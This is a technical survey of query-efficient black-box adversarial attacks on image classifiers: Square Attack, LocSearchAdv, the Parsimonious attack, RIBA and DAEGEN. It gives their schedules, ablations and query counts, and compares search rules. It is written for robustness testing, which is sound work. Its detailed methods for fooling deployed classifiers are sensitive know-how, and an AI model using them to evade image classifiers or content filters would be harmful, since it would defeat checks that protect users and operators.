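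The schedule starts from p, the share of the image that a square covers, and the side is the whole number closest to √(p × w²) for an image w pixels wide. Andriushchenko and colleagues halve p eight times during a run of 10,000 queries, and rescale these points for other budgets. Each halving divides the side by √2. For a 224-pixel image with an initial share of 0.05, this gives:

| Up to query | Share of the image | Side in pixels |
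|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 50 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 200 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 2,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 4,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 6,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 8,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Large squares can change the loss a lot, but once the perturbation is fairly good, most of them make it worse. Small squares allow corrections at that stage, though few images reach it on an ordinary network. Half of the ResNet-50 images that Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked took 11 queries or fewer, so the search had barely moved on from 50-pixel squares to smaller ones. For a VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were usually enough.

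The exact schedule matters little on such networks. With initial shares from 0.0125 to 0.4, the ResNet-50 attack never failed and its mean stayed below 140 queries. In a small replication, Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, moved the halving points. The mean on a ResNet-50 was 78 queries with a schedule close to the original, 74 with a slightly altered one and 92 with one that shrank the squares much sooner. (Wang's "original" list has an extra halving at query 500, so it isn't an exact copy.)

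Wang also tried several squares per query. The mean number of queries on the ResNet-50 rose from 78 with one square to 102 with four and 194 with sixteen. This is probably because the search has to accept or reject all the squares together, so a bad one can spoil a good one.

### Which parts of the design save queries

Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the parts of the attack one at a time and ran each variant on 1,000 ImageNet pictures against a ResNet-50, with a limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. "Scattered" means the attack changed as many pixels as a square contains but picked them at random across the image.

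| Shape | Signs drawn | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per value | Uniform random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One in total | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
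| Square | One per channel | Uniform random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Most of the saving comes from putting the changed pixels next to each other. With independent signs, this alone cuts the mean number of queries from 401 to 153. Using one sign per channel then roughly halves the mean to 73, but on scattered pixels it lowers the mean by only about 15%, from 401 to 339. Using a true square matters little, since rectangles of random proportions need only 20 more queries. The stripes mainly help with the easy images, since they more than halve the median but lower the mean by only a fifth. Over ten runs of the full attack with different random seeds, the mean varied by about 2 queries, so the gap between vertical and horizontal stripes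 is probably real, but the gap between 90 and 91 is too small to be meaningful.

Every variant had a failure rate of 0.0%. The design of the moves affected only the number of queries an attack needed in this test, so even the crudest version would have given a tester the right robust accuracy. But the test was easy, because a limit of 0.05 is generous for an undefended network and 10,000 queries is about 25 times the mean for the worst variant. With a budget of 100 queries, the variants would have had different success rates. The full attack begins to miss images when the limit falls to 4/255, where it fails on 0.3% of the ResNet-50 images and takes a mean of 652 queries on the rest.

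### Why squares suit convolutional networks

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds the products. If the attacker changes each pixel by at most ε, the result can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights over changed pixels. This bound is largest when the whole filter lies over changed pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore ask which shape, for a fixed number of pixels, contains the whole filter at the most positions.

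An s × s filter fits inside an a × b rectangle in (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) positions. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle 14 and a 3 × 12 rectangle 10. A 2 × 18 strip contains none, and scattered pixels almost never contain any. A square, or the nearest shape to one that the number of pixels allows, provably contains the most positions.

This bounds the largest possible change in the first layer, which is very different from the effect on the margin loss. Reaching the bound would also require signs that match the filter's weights, which the attacker doesn't know. Square Attack uses one sign per channel, so a filter whose weights add up to zero in each channel responds only along the square's edges. The argument supports compact shapes but can't explain why all the pixels in a square share one sign per channel.

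Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the benefit of a shared sign by noting that gradients are often roughly constant over small areas. Suppose that the gradient is 1 at all 2,500 pixels of a 50 × 50 square in one channel. With a shared sign, the contributions add up to 2,500 for or against the attacker, and the search discards the candidate if they are against. With independent signs, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √2,500 = 50. The ablation fits this explanation, since the shared sign saved a much larger proportion of the queries on squares than on scattered pixels.

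They also ran the attack on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels. It fooled all three on every image, using an average of 48 to 86 queries depending on the network. The design evidently still works when the filters differ somewhat from ordinary ones, though these were all convolutional networks.

The argument is weaker for vision transformers. ViT-B/16 cuts the image into a fixed grid of 16 × 16 patches and applies the same weights to each patch, which is a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time. A square at least 31 pixels wide contains at least one whole patch wherever it lands. A 25-pixel square contains one only about 39% of the time, an 18-pixel square about 4% of the time, and a 13-pixel square never. Small squares may still work, since a partly covered patch also affects the network, but the geometric reason for preferring them to other shapes no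 longer applies.

Available results suggest that the attack still works on transformers but starts more slowly. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* reports that, with a limit of 0.05, Square Attack fooled a ViT-B/16 on 99.9% of 1,000 images and an Inception v3 on 99.6%. The mean query counts were close, at 204 for the ViT and 221 for the Inception, but the medians were 102 and 31. The paper attributes the slower start to the initial stripes, which Andriushchenko and colleagues chose because convolutional networks are sensitive to them. That is plausible, but the experiment did not include a run on the transformer with a different start, so the squares could also be responsible. *RobustBlack* (2024) also lists uneven performance across architectures and datasets among the attack's weaknesses. Testers could check the cause on their own transformer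 by running a few hundred images with stripes and again with a uniform random start.

### What the convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a random search of this kind approaches a point where the gradient is zero. The proof has two main conditions on the random update δ. Its average size must be bounded, and it must have some overlap with every possible direction v:

> E|⟨δ, v⟩| ≥ C̃ · γ · ‖v‖

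Here ⟨δ, v⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, E is the average over random draws, γ is the step size, and C̃ is a positive constant. If this holds, then in a run of T steps with γ proportional to 1/√T, the smallest expected gradient is at most a constant divided by √T, so taking four times as many steps halves the bound.

The actual l∞ attack doesn't meet the overlap condition. Suppose a direction v alternates between +1 and −1 like a chessboard. Every 2 × 2 square covers two +1s and two −1s, and because the square has a single sign per channel, its products with v cancel. If the loss could fall only along this pattern, 2 × 2 squares would never lower it. The proof does apply to a variant that draws a separate sign for every value in the square, because the products then don't always cancel. In the ablation, this variant took a mean of 153 queries, twice as many as the version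 people use.

Even for that variant, the proof omits the clipping to the norm limit and assumes a smooth loss, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation. A point with zero gradient may also be a local optimum at which the model still classifies the image correctly. The proof therefore gives no reason to treat a failed attack as evidence of robustness.

### Moving the perturbation under an l2 limit

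Under an l2 limit, a search that has used its whole allowance can't enlarge the change in one place without shrinking it elsewhere. The l2 Square Attack does both in one move by picking two square windows at random, erasing the perturbation in one, and using the freed allowance to strengthen the perturbation in the other.

Suppose that in one colour channel the perturbation has length 0.3 in window A and 0.4 in window B, and the windows don't overlap. The attack sets B to zero and gives A a length of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the total length stays the same. If clipping to the valid pixel range has shortened the perturbation, A also receives a share of the missing length. The attack mixes A's old content with a new pattern, which keeps part of its earlier progress.

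The fresh pattern has two halves with opposite signs. Each half is strongest at its centre and fades outwards, because successful l2 perturbations tend to have large changes in a few places and small ones elsewhere. The attack starts with a 5 × 5 grid of these patterns and an initial share of 0.1, which makes the first windows 71 pixels wide on an image 224 pixels wide.

Here the choice of move affected the success rate as well as the number of queries. With a limit of 5 on the same ResNet-50, the standard design failed on 0.7% of the images and took a mean of 616 queries. A version with a random sign for every value in the pattern failed on 3.3% and took a mean of 1,050. The start mattered less than under l∞. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried four starts with the standard move, and the mean number of queries ranged from 616 to 696.

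### Learning which squares to try

Square Attack picks colours with equal probability and shrinks its squares on a fixed schedule, regardless of progress. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) replaced both rules with small neural networks, each with two hidden layers of ten units. One network sets the size of the next square, based on how many queries the attack has used and how often recent squares lowered the loss. The other sets the colour and also tracks how often each colour has worked. The positions stay random, and the search still keeps a square only if it lowers the loss.

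They trained the two networks together on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with white-box access to a single adversarially trained ResNet-18. The training rewarded each proposed square only for its immediate effect on the loss, not for making later gains possible. Once the networks are trained, the attack needs only scores from its target. The learned size rule shrinks the squares more slowly while many of them are succeeding, which makes sense because coarse changes are still effective at that stage. Against one adversarially trained network, the colour rule chose black squares and white squares about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% each under an even draw.

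Yatsura and colleagues tested the result on 16 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. They compared it with the better of two hand-made schedules, the original one and the one in AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes Square Attack. The gain is the further drop in robust accuracy, in percentage points:

| Query budget | Mean gain | Range over the 16 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 to 5.6 |
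| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 to 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 to 1.0 |

The learned rules help when queries are scarce but make almost no difference at 5,000 queries. Most of the improvement comes from the size rule. On the one network where the two rules were tested separately in detail, the size rule lowered robust accuracy at 500 queries from 80.6% with the original schedule to 76.9%, and adding the colour rule lowered it no further. At 5,000 queries, the size rule alone was no better than the original schedule.

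On undefended ImageNet networks, the gains were sometimes much larger. In a targeted attack on a ResNet-50 with 5,000 queries, the share of images that resisted fell from 34.4% to 12.1%. But on Inception v3, the learned version was slightly worse in the untargeted attack at the larger budgets, leaving 1.3% robust accuracy after 5,000 queries against 1.0% for the original. These tests also used the original schedule with small initial squares as the baseline, and did not include AutoAttack's schedule. All three were compared on an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50, where robust accuracy at 500 queries was 59.8% with the original schedule, 54.6% with AutoAttack's and 52.5% with the learned rules. Most of that improvement was available without any training, by starting with larger squares.

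RIBA, a reinforcement-learning attack from 2026, learns a new distribution of perturbations for every image. It stores a mean and a spread for each value of the perturbation, draws a complete perturbation from them, and queries the model. A second network, with a hidden layer of only six units, learns from past queries to predict how well a perturbation will work. RIBA uses these predictions to adjust the means and spreads 120 times before it sends the next query. It is not hill climbing, because it does not keep or restore a current image, but it uses computing time to avoid bad candidates that a local search would have to test with queries.

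RIBA also relies on blocks. For the 224-pixel ImageNet pictures it learns a 32 × 32 pattern and enlarges it, so each learned value governs an area about 7 pixels wide. These are its results against Square Attack, with the l∞ limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet:

| Target | Square Attack, mean / median queries | RIBA, mean / median queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 147 / 67 | 107 / 50 |
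| Inception v3, ImageNet | 221 / 31 | 239 / 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 204 / 102 | 311 / 79 |

Success rates were at least 99.2% in every case. RIBA was clearly faster than Square Attack only on the ResNet-18, the network its developers used to tune its settings. On the transformer, RIBA was faster for the typical image but slower on average, so it must have needed very many queries for some images. On Inception v3, Square Attack was faster on most images, but on the hardest 5% it averaged 2,779 queries, compared with 2,069 for RIBA.

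Later work has used squares with other search rules. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) describes a perturbation as a list of 50 squares, each with a size, position and colour, and uses other optimisation methods to adjust the whole list. Its baseline is Square Attack, which tries one square at a time.

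## Accepting the first improvement or the best one

SimBA and Square Attack use first improvement. With best improvement, each step takes more queries but lowers the loss further. Which rule needs fewer queries overall depends on how much the candidates differ in their effect on the loss and on how many changes the attacker may make.

### Eight blocks, worked through

Suppose that an image has a margin loss of 1.0 and that the attacker can flip each of eight blocks once. Each flip changes the margin by a fixed amount, regardless of the other blocks:

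> −0.50, −0.40, −0.25, −0.10, +0.10, +0.25, +0.40, +0.50

The margin starts at 1.00, and the model errs when it falls below zero. The four useful flips together lower it by 1.25, and the three strongest lower it by 1.15. Without the −0.25 flip, the other three lower it by exactly 1.00, which isn't enough because the margin is then zero, not below it. The attack therefore succeeds exactly when it has made all three of the strongest flips. The counts below exclude the query for the starting image.

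First improvement tries the blocks in random order and keeps every flip that lowers the margin, so it finishes when it reaches the last of the three strong blocks. The strong blocks divide the other five blocks into four gaps, each 1.25 blocks long on average. The last strong block comes after three of these gaps and the other two strong blocks, so first improvement needs 3 + 3 × 1.25 = 6.75 queries on average.

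Best improvement with full rescans queries all eight blocks and keeps the −0.50 flip, then queries the other seven and keeps the −0.40 flip. In the third round it can stop as soon as it tries the −0.25 flip, which fools the model. With six blocks left, this takes 3.5 queries on average, so the average total is 8 + 7 + 3.5 = 18.5.

Most of the rescanning is wasted here because the effect of a flip never changes. A search that stores the gains from the first scan needs only 10 queries. The first eight queries are the scan, which already includes the image with the −0.50 flip. The ninth adds the −0.40 flip, and the tenth adds the −0.25 flip.

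First improvement uses the fewest queries of the three but changes more of the image. It flips the three strong blocks, and it also flips the weak −0.10 block unless that block comes last among the four useful ones, which happens a quarter of the time. On average it changes 3 + 0.75 = 3.75 blocks, whereas best improvement always changes 3.

Now suppose that the attacker may change only three blocks and can't undo a change. First improvement then succeeds only if the weak block comes last of the four useful ones, which happens in a quarter of runs. Each run ends when the search has found three useful blocks. The four useful blocks split the order into five gaps, which hold an average of 0.8 harmful blocks each, so a run takes 3 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4 queries on average. If the attacker restarts with a new random order after each failure, success takes an average of four runs, or 21.6 queries.

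| Rule | Mean queries, no limit | Mean blocks changed | Mean queries, three-block limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First improvement | 6.75 | 3.75 | 21.6, with restarts |
| Best improvement, full rescans | 18.5 | 3 | 18.5 |
| Best improvement, remembered gains | 10 | 3 | 10 |

First improvement lowers the margin more per query, but best improvement lowers it more per changed block, so a limit on changed blocks reverses the ranking. Over a full pass of eight queries, first improvement lowers the margin by 1.25, which is 0.156 per query and 0.31 per changed block. The first round of best improvement also takes eight queries and lowers the margin by 0.50, which is 0.0625 per query and 0.50 per changed block.

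Suppose a search makes k queries, each testing one candidate change, and the effects of the changes add up. If the search keeps only the best candidate, the loss falls by the largest single drop. If it keeps every candidate that helps, the loss falls by the sum of all the drops, which is at least as large. Scanning the candidates before choosing one can then help only if the number of changes is limited. If the effects interact, scanning first has another advantage, because a weak early choice can lead the search into a local optimum.

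The norm determines how much of the allowed perturbation each change uses. In an l∞ attack that holds every value at +ε or −ε, flipping a block uses no more of it, so an unnecessary flip does no harm. Under an l2 limit, each step that a SimBA-style search accepts uses some of the allowance, so weak steps leave less room for strong ones. A limit on the number of changed pixels is the strictest, but Sparse-RS can still accept the first improvement because its swaps restore badly chosen pixels to their original values.

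### LocSearchAdv, a near-best rule

LocSearchAdv, the 2016 attack of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, scans a set of pixels and then changes the best five at once. Each round goes like this:

1. For every pixel in the set, copy the current image, push that one pixel to a strong test value, and query the probability of the true class.
2. Choose the five pixels whose copies gave the lowest probability.
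3. Change those five pixels in the current image by a smaller amount, multiplying each of their colour values by 1.5. If a value leaves the valid range, wrap it round to the other end.
4. Query the new image and stop if the model errs.
5. Form the next set from squares 10 pixels wide around the five changed pixels, leaving out any pixel changed in the last 30 rounds.

The first set is a random 10% of all pixels, or about 5,018 in a 224 × 224 image. Each pixel takes one query, so the attack makes about 5,000 queries before its first change. Each later round tests five squares of 10 × 10 pixels, which takes at most 500 queries, and fewer when the squares overlap. (The printed formula includes both ends of each square, which would make the squares 11 pixels wide and the maximum 605.) If all 150 permitted rounds used 500 queries each, the total would be about 80,000.

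Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report running times but no query counts. Their successful attacks on one ImageNet network, VGG CNN-S, changed 0.43% of the pixels on average, or about 216. At five pixels a round, this takes about 43 rounds if the attack changes no pixel twice, which means up to 26,000 queries for a typical success. The 2017 workshop version, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, claims that the number of changed pixels also bounds the average number of queries. This can't be true of their algorithm, because the first round alone takes more than 20 times 216 queries.

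The published success figures also need converting, because they are error rates over all test images, including those the network got wrong before the attack. On VGG CNN-S, the error rate rose from 58.27% to 93.59%. The network initially classified 41.73% of the images correctly, and the attack fooled it on 35.32% of the images, a success rate of 84.6%. The table applies the same conversion to all four ImageNet networks and to FGSM, the white-box method used for comparison.

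| Network | Error before | Error after LocSearchAdv | Success rate, LocSearchAdv | Success rate, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG CNN-S | 58.27% | 93.59% | 84.6% | 65.3% |
| VGG CNN-M | 58.96% | 91.36% | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| VGG CNN-M 2048 | 58.80% | 92.82% | 82.6% | 71.9% |
| VGG-19 | 46.40% | 72.07% | 47.9% | 72.1% |

The attack succeeded on fewer than half of the images against VGG-19, the most accurate of the four networks, even though it could change up to 750 pixels. Targeted attacks were also harder. In the workshop version, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report success rates on CIFAR-10 from 20.9% when the target class was "frog" to 71.6% when it was "bird".

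The scan did find influential pixels. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient, which the attack has no access to. The top tenth of that ranking contained more than 23% of the pixels that LocSearchAdv chose, compared with 10% for a random choice. Most of the chosen pixels were still outside the top tenth. One likely reason is that after the first round the attack searches only near pixels it has already changed.

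The attack also moves to an image it has never tested, because it measures pixels one at a time with a strong change and then applies a weaker change to five of them together. If the effects add up, this saves queries. In the eight-block example, flipping the three best blocks together would take 9 queries instead of 10. If the effects interact, the five changes together may help less than expected or even raise the probability, and LocSearchAdv would keep them anyway because it never rejects a move. The test values also have no upper limit, so some test images may have pixels outside the valid range. A tester with direct access to the network can query such images, but an online service that takes ordinary picture files can't accept them.

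Anyone who implements LocSearchAdv from the paper should also check the sort order. The printed algorithm defines an image's score as the probability of the true class, sorts the images by descending score and takes the first five. It would therefore choose the pixels that lower the probability least, or even raise it. This contradicts the accompanying text, where pixels that cause a larger decrease are preferred. The workshop version keeps the descending order and adds a targeted attack that sorts images by the target class's probability in ascending order, which is also wrong. Both printed orders would be right if "score" meant the decrease in probability, so the mistake is probably in the definition. With the printed definition, an untargeted attack should sort in ascending order.

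### Remembering gains in the Parsimonious attack

The attack in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) is designed to choose the best flip without rescanning every block. It works under an l∞ limit and sets every block to +ε or −ε. Its list of blocks at +ε starts empty, so the first image has −ε added everywhere.

The attack alternates between an insertion phase, which moves blocks from −ε to +ε, and a deletion phase, which moves blocks back to −ε. Each phase makes the most helpful moves first and stops when no move helps. Deletion lets the search undo early choices that later ones have made unhelpful.

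A plain version would query every remaining block before each move. Moon and colleagues use lazy evaluation instead, an older technique from general optimisation. It stores the last measured gain of every block in a heap, a data structure that always returns the largest entry first, and then repeats these steps:

1. Take the block with the largest stored gain and query its current gain.
2. If the new gain is positive and still larger than every other stored gain, accept the flip.
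3. If the new gain is the largest but isn't positive, end the phase.
4. Otherwise, put the block back into the heap with its new gain and go to step 1.

In the eight-block example, this is the search with remembered gains. Now suppose the effects interact, so that making the −0.50 flip reduces the gain of the −0.40 flip from 0.40 to 0.20. The search queries the −0.40 flip first and puts it back, because 0.20 is less than the 0.25 stored for the next block. It then queries that next block, whose gain is still 0.25, and accepts the flip. This takes two queries, whereas a full rescan would take seven.

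#### When an old gain is a safe guide

Lazy evaluation is certain to find the best flip only if gains never grow as the search adds blocks. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. Write F(S) for the attack's progress when the blocks in set S are at +ε, and Δ(e | S) for the gain from adding block e:

> Δ(e | S) = F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S)

F is submodular if Δ(e | A) ≥ Δ(e | B) whenever B contains all of A and e is in neither. Adding a block later then helps at most as much as adding it earlier would have, so its stored gain is an upper limit on its current gain. If a freshly measured gain is larger than all the other stored gains, it must also be larger than all the other current gains.

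This doesn't always hold for neural networks, and Moon and colleagues give a counterexample with two pixels. Both pixels start at 0, ε is 1, and the loss, which their attack tries to raise, is ln(1 + e^(x₁ + x₂)). With both pixels at −1, the loss is 0.13. Raising the second pixel to +1 gives 0.69, a gain of 0.57. But if the first pixel is already at +1, raising the second takes the loss from 0.69 to 2.13, a gain of 1.43. The gain more than doubles, so the stored value of 0.57 would be far too low.

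This loss has the same shape as cross-entropy, which is nearly flat while the model is confident and gets steeper as its confidence falls. Many gains are therefore likely to grow together early in an attack. A newly measured gain then tends to be larger than the gains measured earlier for other blocks, so the search accepts the flip immediately, even if flipping another block would now give a larger gain. This mistake requires no extra queries, but it makes the rule behave more like first improvement.

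Moon and colleagues argue that greedy methods still work well if the loss is close to submodular. In their test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, insertion alone reached about the same loss as white-box PGD, and insertion with deletion reached a slightly higher loss. This is one of the few tests on images in which only the search rule changed, but it measures the benefit of undoing changes, not of choosing the best change.

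They also prove that, for a submodular function, a search that runs until no single insertion or deletion helps reaches at least a third of the best possible value, provided that it also considers the image with every sign reversed. For a function that isn't submodular, the bound has a penalty that grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks, so it may guarantee nothing for an image with many blocks. In practice, the attack also doesn't keep searching until no single insertion or deletion helps, because it runs each phase only once per block size and stops when the budget runs out.

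#### Batches, blocks and results

Remembering gains doesn't reduce the work of the first scan. Moon and colleagues reduce it in two ways. The attack starts with large blocks, and after processing them it splits each into four smaller ones with the same sign. It also divides the blocks into batches of 64 and finishes insertion and deletion in one batch before moving to the next.

On ImageNet, the attack builds its perturbation on a 256 × 256 grid and enlarges it to fit the image. The first blocks are 32 grid pixels wide, which gives 8 × 8 positions in three colour channels, or 192 blocks. Because the search works in batches, it can make its first informed flip after scanning 64 blocks. Each split quadruples the number of blocks, to 768, then 3,072, then 12,288, so a budget of 10,000 queries runs out before the search can finish a full scan at the fourth size.

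Moon and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 ImageNet images against an Inception v3 network, with an l∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. They also tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against an adversarially trained network, with a limit of 8/255 and up to 20,000 queries. NES and Bandits both estimate gradients.

| Attack | ImageNet success rate | ImageNet queries, mean / median | CIFAR-10 success rate | CIFAR-10 queries, mean / median |
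|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 722 / 237 | 48.0% | 1,261 / 356 |
| Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 / 286 | 38.6% | 1,877 / 459 |
| NES | 80.3% | 1,660 / 900 | 29.5% | 2,872 / 900 |
| PGD (white-box) | 99.9% | – | 47.2% | – |

The mean query count covers only successful attacks, so an attack looks worse if it also solves hard images that take many queries. For a fairer comparison, Moon and colleagues also averaged over only the ImageNet images that NES had solved. On those, the Parsimonious attack took 376 queries on average and Bandits took 603. The Parsimonious attack's lead over PGD on CIFAR-10 is eight images out of 1,000, which is weak evidence that it is the stronger attack, especially as PGD ran for only 20 steps.

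Judging by the median of 237 queries, the large blocks matter a lot. Scanning the first 192 blocks takes 192 queries, not counting repeat measurements, so on half of the images the attack probably fooled the model during or soon after its first pass. The finer blocks matter more under a tight limit. With a limit of 0.01, the success rate fell to 81.3%, while PGD still fooled the same network on 99.5% of images. The search therefore failed on nearly a fifth of the images, even though most of those had an adversarial image within the limit.

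Against an Inception v3 at the same limit of 0.05, the Parsimonious attack averaged 722 queries for untargeted attacks and 7,485 for targeted ones, while Square Attack averaged 197 and 4,584. A careful choice among fixed blocks can therefore take more queries than a quick choice among better moves. But the two attacks also differ in their starting images, moves and losses, so this comparison doesn't show that first improvement is the better rule.

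### Putting the size of the change into the score

A first-improvement search can avoid weak changes without scanning all the candidates if the score penalizes such changes. *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020) uses such a score in DAEGEN, an attack that looks for images on which two models disagree. DAEGEN sets a random pixel to a random value, queries both models, and keeps the change only if the score rises. The score rises with the difference between the two models' outputs and falls with the l2 distance from the original image.

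In the eight-block example, suppose the search minimises the margin plus a penalty of 0.15 for each changed block. The −0.10 flip then raises the total by 0.05, so the search rejects it. The three strong flips still lower the total, by 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10. First improvement therefore changes exactly three blocks in every run and always succeeds under the three-block limit. It still takes 6.75 queries on average.

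The penalty has to be the right size, though. At 0.05 per block, the search still accepts the weak flip. At 0.30, it also rejects the −0.25 flip and gets stuck with a margin of 0.10. Any penalty between 0.10 and 0.25 works in this example, but an attacker who doesn't know the effects in advance can't work out that range. A practical alternative is to search without a penalty until the model errs, then try undoing each change, which takes one query per change.

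Matos Júnior and colleagues report that DAEGEN found an image on which the models disagreed in 99.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for SimBA, though DAEGEN's l2 distances were slightly larger. SimBA was at a disadvantage because it attacked only one model, and Matos Júnior and colleagues checked afterwards whether the second model gave a different answer, while DAEGEN used both models' outputs throughout. The gap is therefore weak evidence about acceptance rules, especially since both attacks accept the first improvement.

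### Evidence from general optimisation

Researchers in general optimisation have compared the two rules using the same moves for both. In most of their test problems, a solution is a short string of bits and a move flips one bit. This resembles flipping a block between +ε and −ε, but on a far smaller scale.

*Inventory of the 12 007 Low-Dimensional Pseudo-Boolean Landscapes* (Liefooghe and Verel, 2026) covers every possible problem with up to three bits. A search that only compares solutions is affected only by how the solutions rank and which ones are neighbours. Liefooghe and Verel therefore grouped problems that differ only in the names of the bits or in which value counts as 0, which left 14 classes with two bits and 11,991 with three. For each class, they calculated how often a single run finds the best solution and how many evaluations a search needs on average if it restarts from a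 random point whenever it gets stuck.

With two bits, best improvement succeeded at least as often as first improvement in all 14 classes. But first improvement with restarts needed fewer evaluations in 10 classes, more in 3 and the same number in 1. With three bits the results were similar:

| Three-bit classes | Best improvement ahead | First improvement ahead | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a single run | 7,268 (61%) | 653 (5%) | 4,070 (34%) |
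| Evaluations with restarts | 4,916 (41%) | 7,064 (59%) | 11 (under 1%) |

Counting classes overstates the advantage of first improvement. First improvement was faster in 10 of the 14 two-bit classes, but it saved at most 0.625 evaluations in those classes and needed 1.67 more in its worst two. Averaged over all 14 classes, the two rules are almost equal, at 4.54 evaluations for first improvement and 4.56 for best improvement. Neither the count nor the average accounts for how common each class is in real problems.

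One of those two worst classes has the same structure as the earlier example of two squares. Averaged over its four starting points, best improvement succeeds 75% of the time and first improvement 50%. With restarts, best improvement needs 5.33 evaluations on average and first improvement needs 7.

An attack would need fewer queries than that, because it can stop as soon as the margin is negative, while a general search has to check all the neighbours of the best solution before stopping. If both searches stop once the margin is negative, best improvement still needs fewer queries on average in this example, 3 compared with 5 for first improvement. But the example favours best improvement because a full scan covers only two neighbours. With 192 blocks, a full scan takes 192 queries for a single step.

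Ochoa and colleagues compared the rules on somewhat larger problems called NK landscapes. These are strings of N bits in which each bit's contribution also depends on K others, so a higher K gives more local optima. With 14 or 16 bits, first improvement was slightly less likely to reach the best solution in a single run. On the most rugged 16-bit problems, getting from other local optima to the best one took an expected 391 random bit flips with first improvement, compared with 162 with best improvement.

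Ochoa and colleagues still suggest that first improvement is the better rule for these problems, because they expect it to take N times fewer evaluations to explore the area around a local optimum. With 16 bits, a 16-fold reduction would easily make up for a path 2.4 times as long. But the reduction is only that large while nearly every neighbour is an improvement. Close to a local optimum, first improvement may have to try most of the 16 neighbours before it finds a better one. They describe their evidence from actual searches as preliminary.

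The better choice also depends on the type of problem. Gašperov, Đurasević and Jakobović (2023), in *A Search for Nonlinear Balanced Boolean Functions by Leveraging Phenotypic Properties*, summarise earlier work as favouring first improvement on the great majority of landscapes, with best improvement sometimes doing better on very smooth ones. They search for functions useful in cryptography, and under their basic quality measure a move can raise the score by only 2, so once the search has found an improving move, scanning the rest can't find a better one.

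The same reasoning applies to images. Nearly all of SimBA's low-frequency waves lower the true-class probability, so skipping a helpful wave to look for a better one will often gain little. Single pixels differ more in their effects, and if only a few may change, choosing them well is worth some queries. But a search can choose well without a full scan, since Sparse-RS did better with its swaps than CornerSearch did by scanning every pixel.

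### The missing comparison on images

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, Moon and colleagues, and Matos Júnior and colleagues all compare whole attacks, which differ in their moves, starting images and losses as well as their acceptance rules. None of them compares the two acceptance rules on an image classifier with the moves held fixed. The results from bit strings favour first improvement when queries are scarce, but they don't show how many queries it would save on a 224 × 224 image.

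A tester could measure the effect of the acceptance rule with a small change to the Parsimonious attack, whose batch size sets how many candidates the search compares before it moves. With a batch of one, the attack keeps any flip that helps, which is first improvement. With a batch of 192, it scans all the large blocks before its first flip, which is best improvement with remembered gains. Moon and colleagues used batches of 64 in every experiment, so their results don't show whether that size is a good compromise. Running the attack with batches of 1, 8, 64 and 192 on the same few hundred images, with the same loss and block order, would isolate most of the effect. With a batch of one, the deletion phase should skip its query, because the earlier query already showed that undoing the flip would make things worse.

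## Getting out of local optima

A search that hasn't yet fooled the model can stop making progress for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. At a local optimum, every available move raises the loss. When the scores are flat, good and bad moves get the same score, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. And a search that can't undo its moves may use up its norm limit on weak changes, leaving no room for strong ones.

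### Reading the log of a stalled run

For every query, a tester looking for the cause should save the candidate's loss, whether the search kept the candidate, and the size of the total change so far.

| What the log shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Rejected candidates have many different losses, all above the current one | Local optimum, or very few useful moves left |
| Many rejected candidates have exactly the current loss | Flat or rounded scores |
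| The change reached the norm limit while the loss was still falling | Moves that the search can't undo |
| A candidate still lowers the loss now and then | Slow progress, not a stall |

A long run of rejections can be weak evidence of a local optimum, because a random search may keep missing the few moves that would help. If a fraction p of all moves would help, a search that draws moves at random has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of missing them n times in a row. With p = 1%, the chance of 300 misses in a row is about 5%. So after 300 rejections, probably fewer than 1% of moves would help, but it takes about 3,000 rejections to conclude with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% would.

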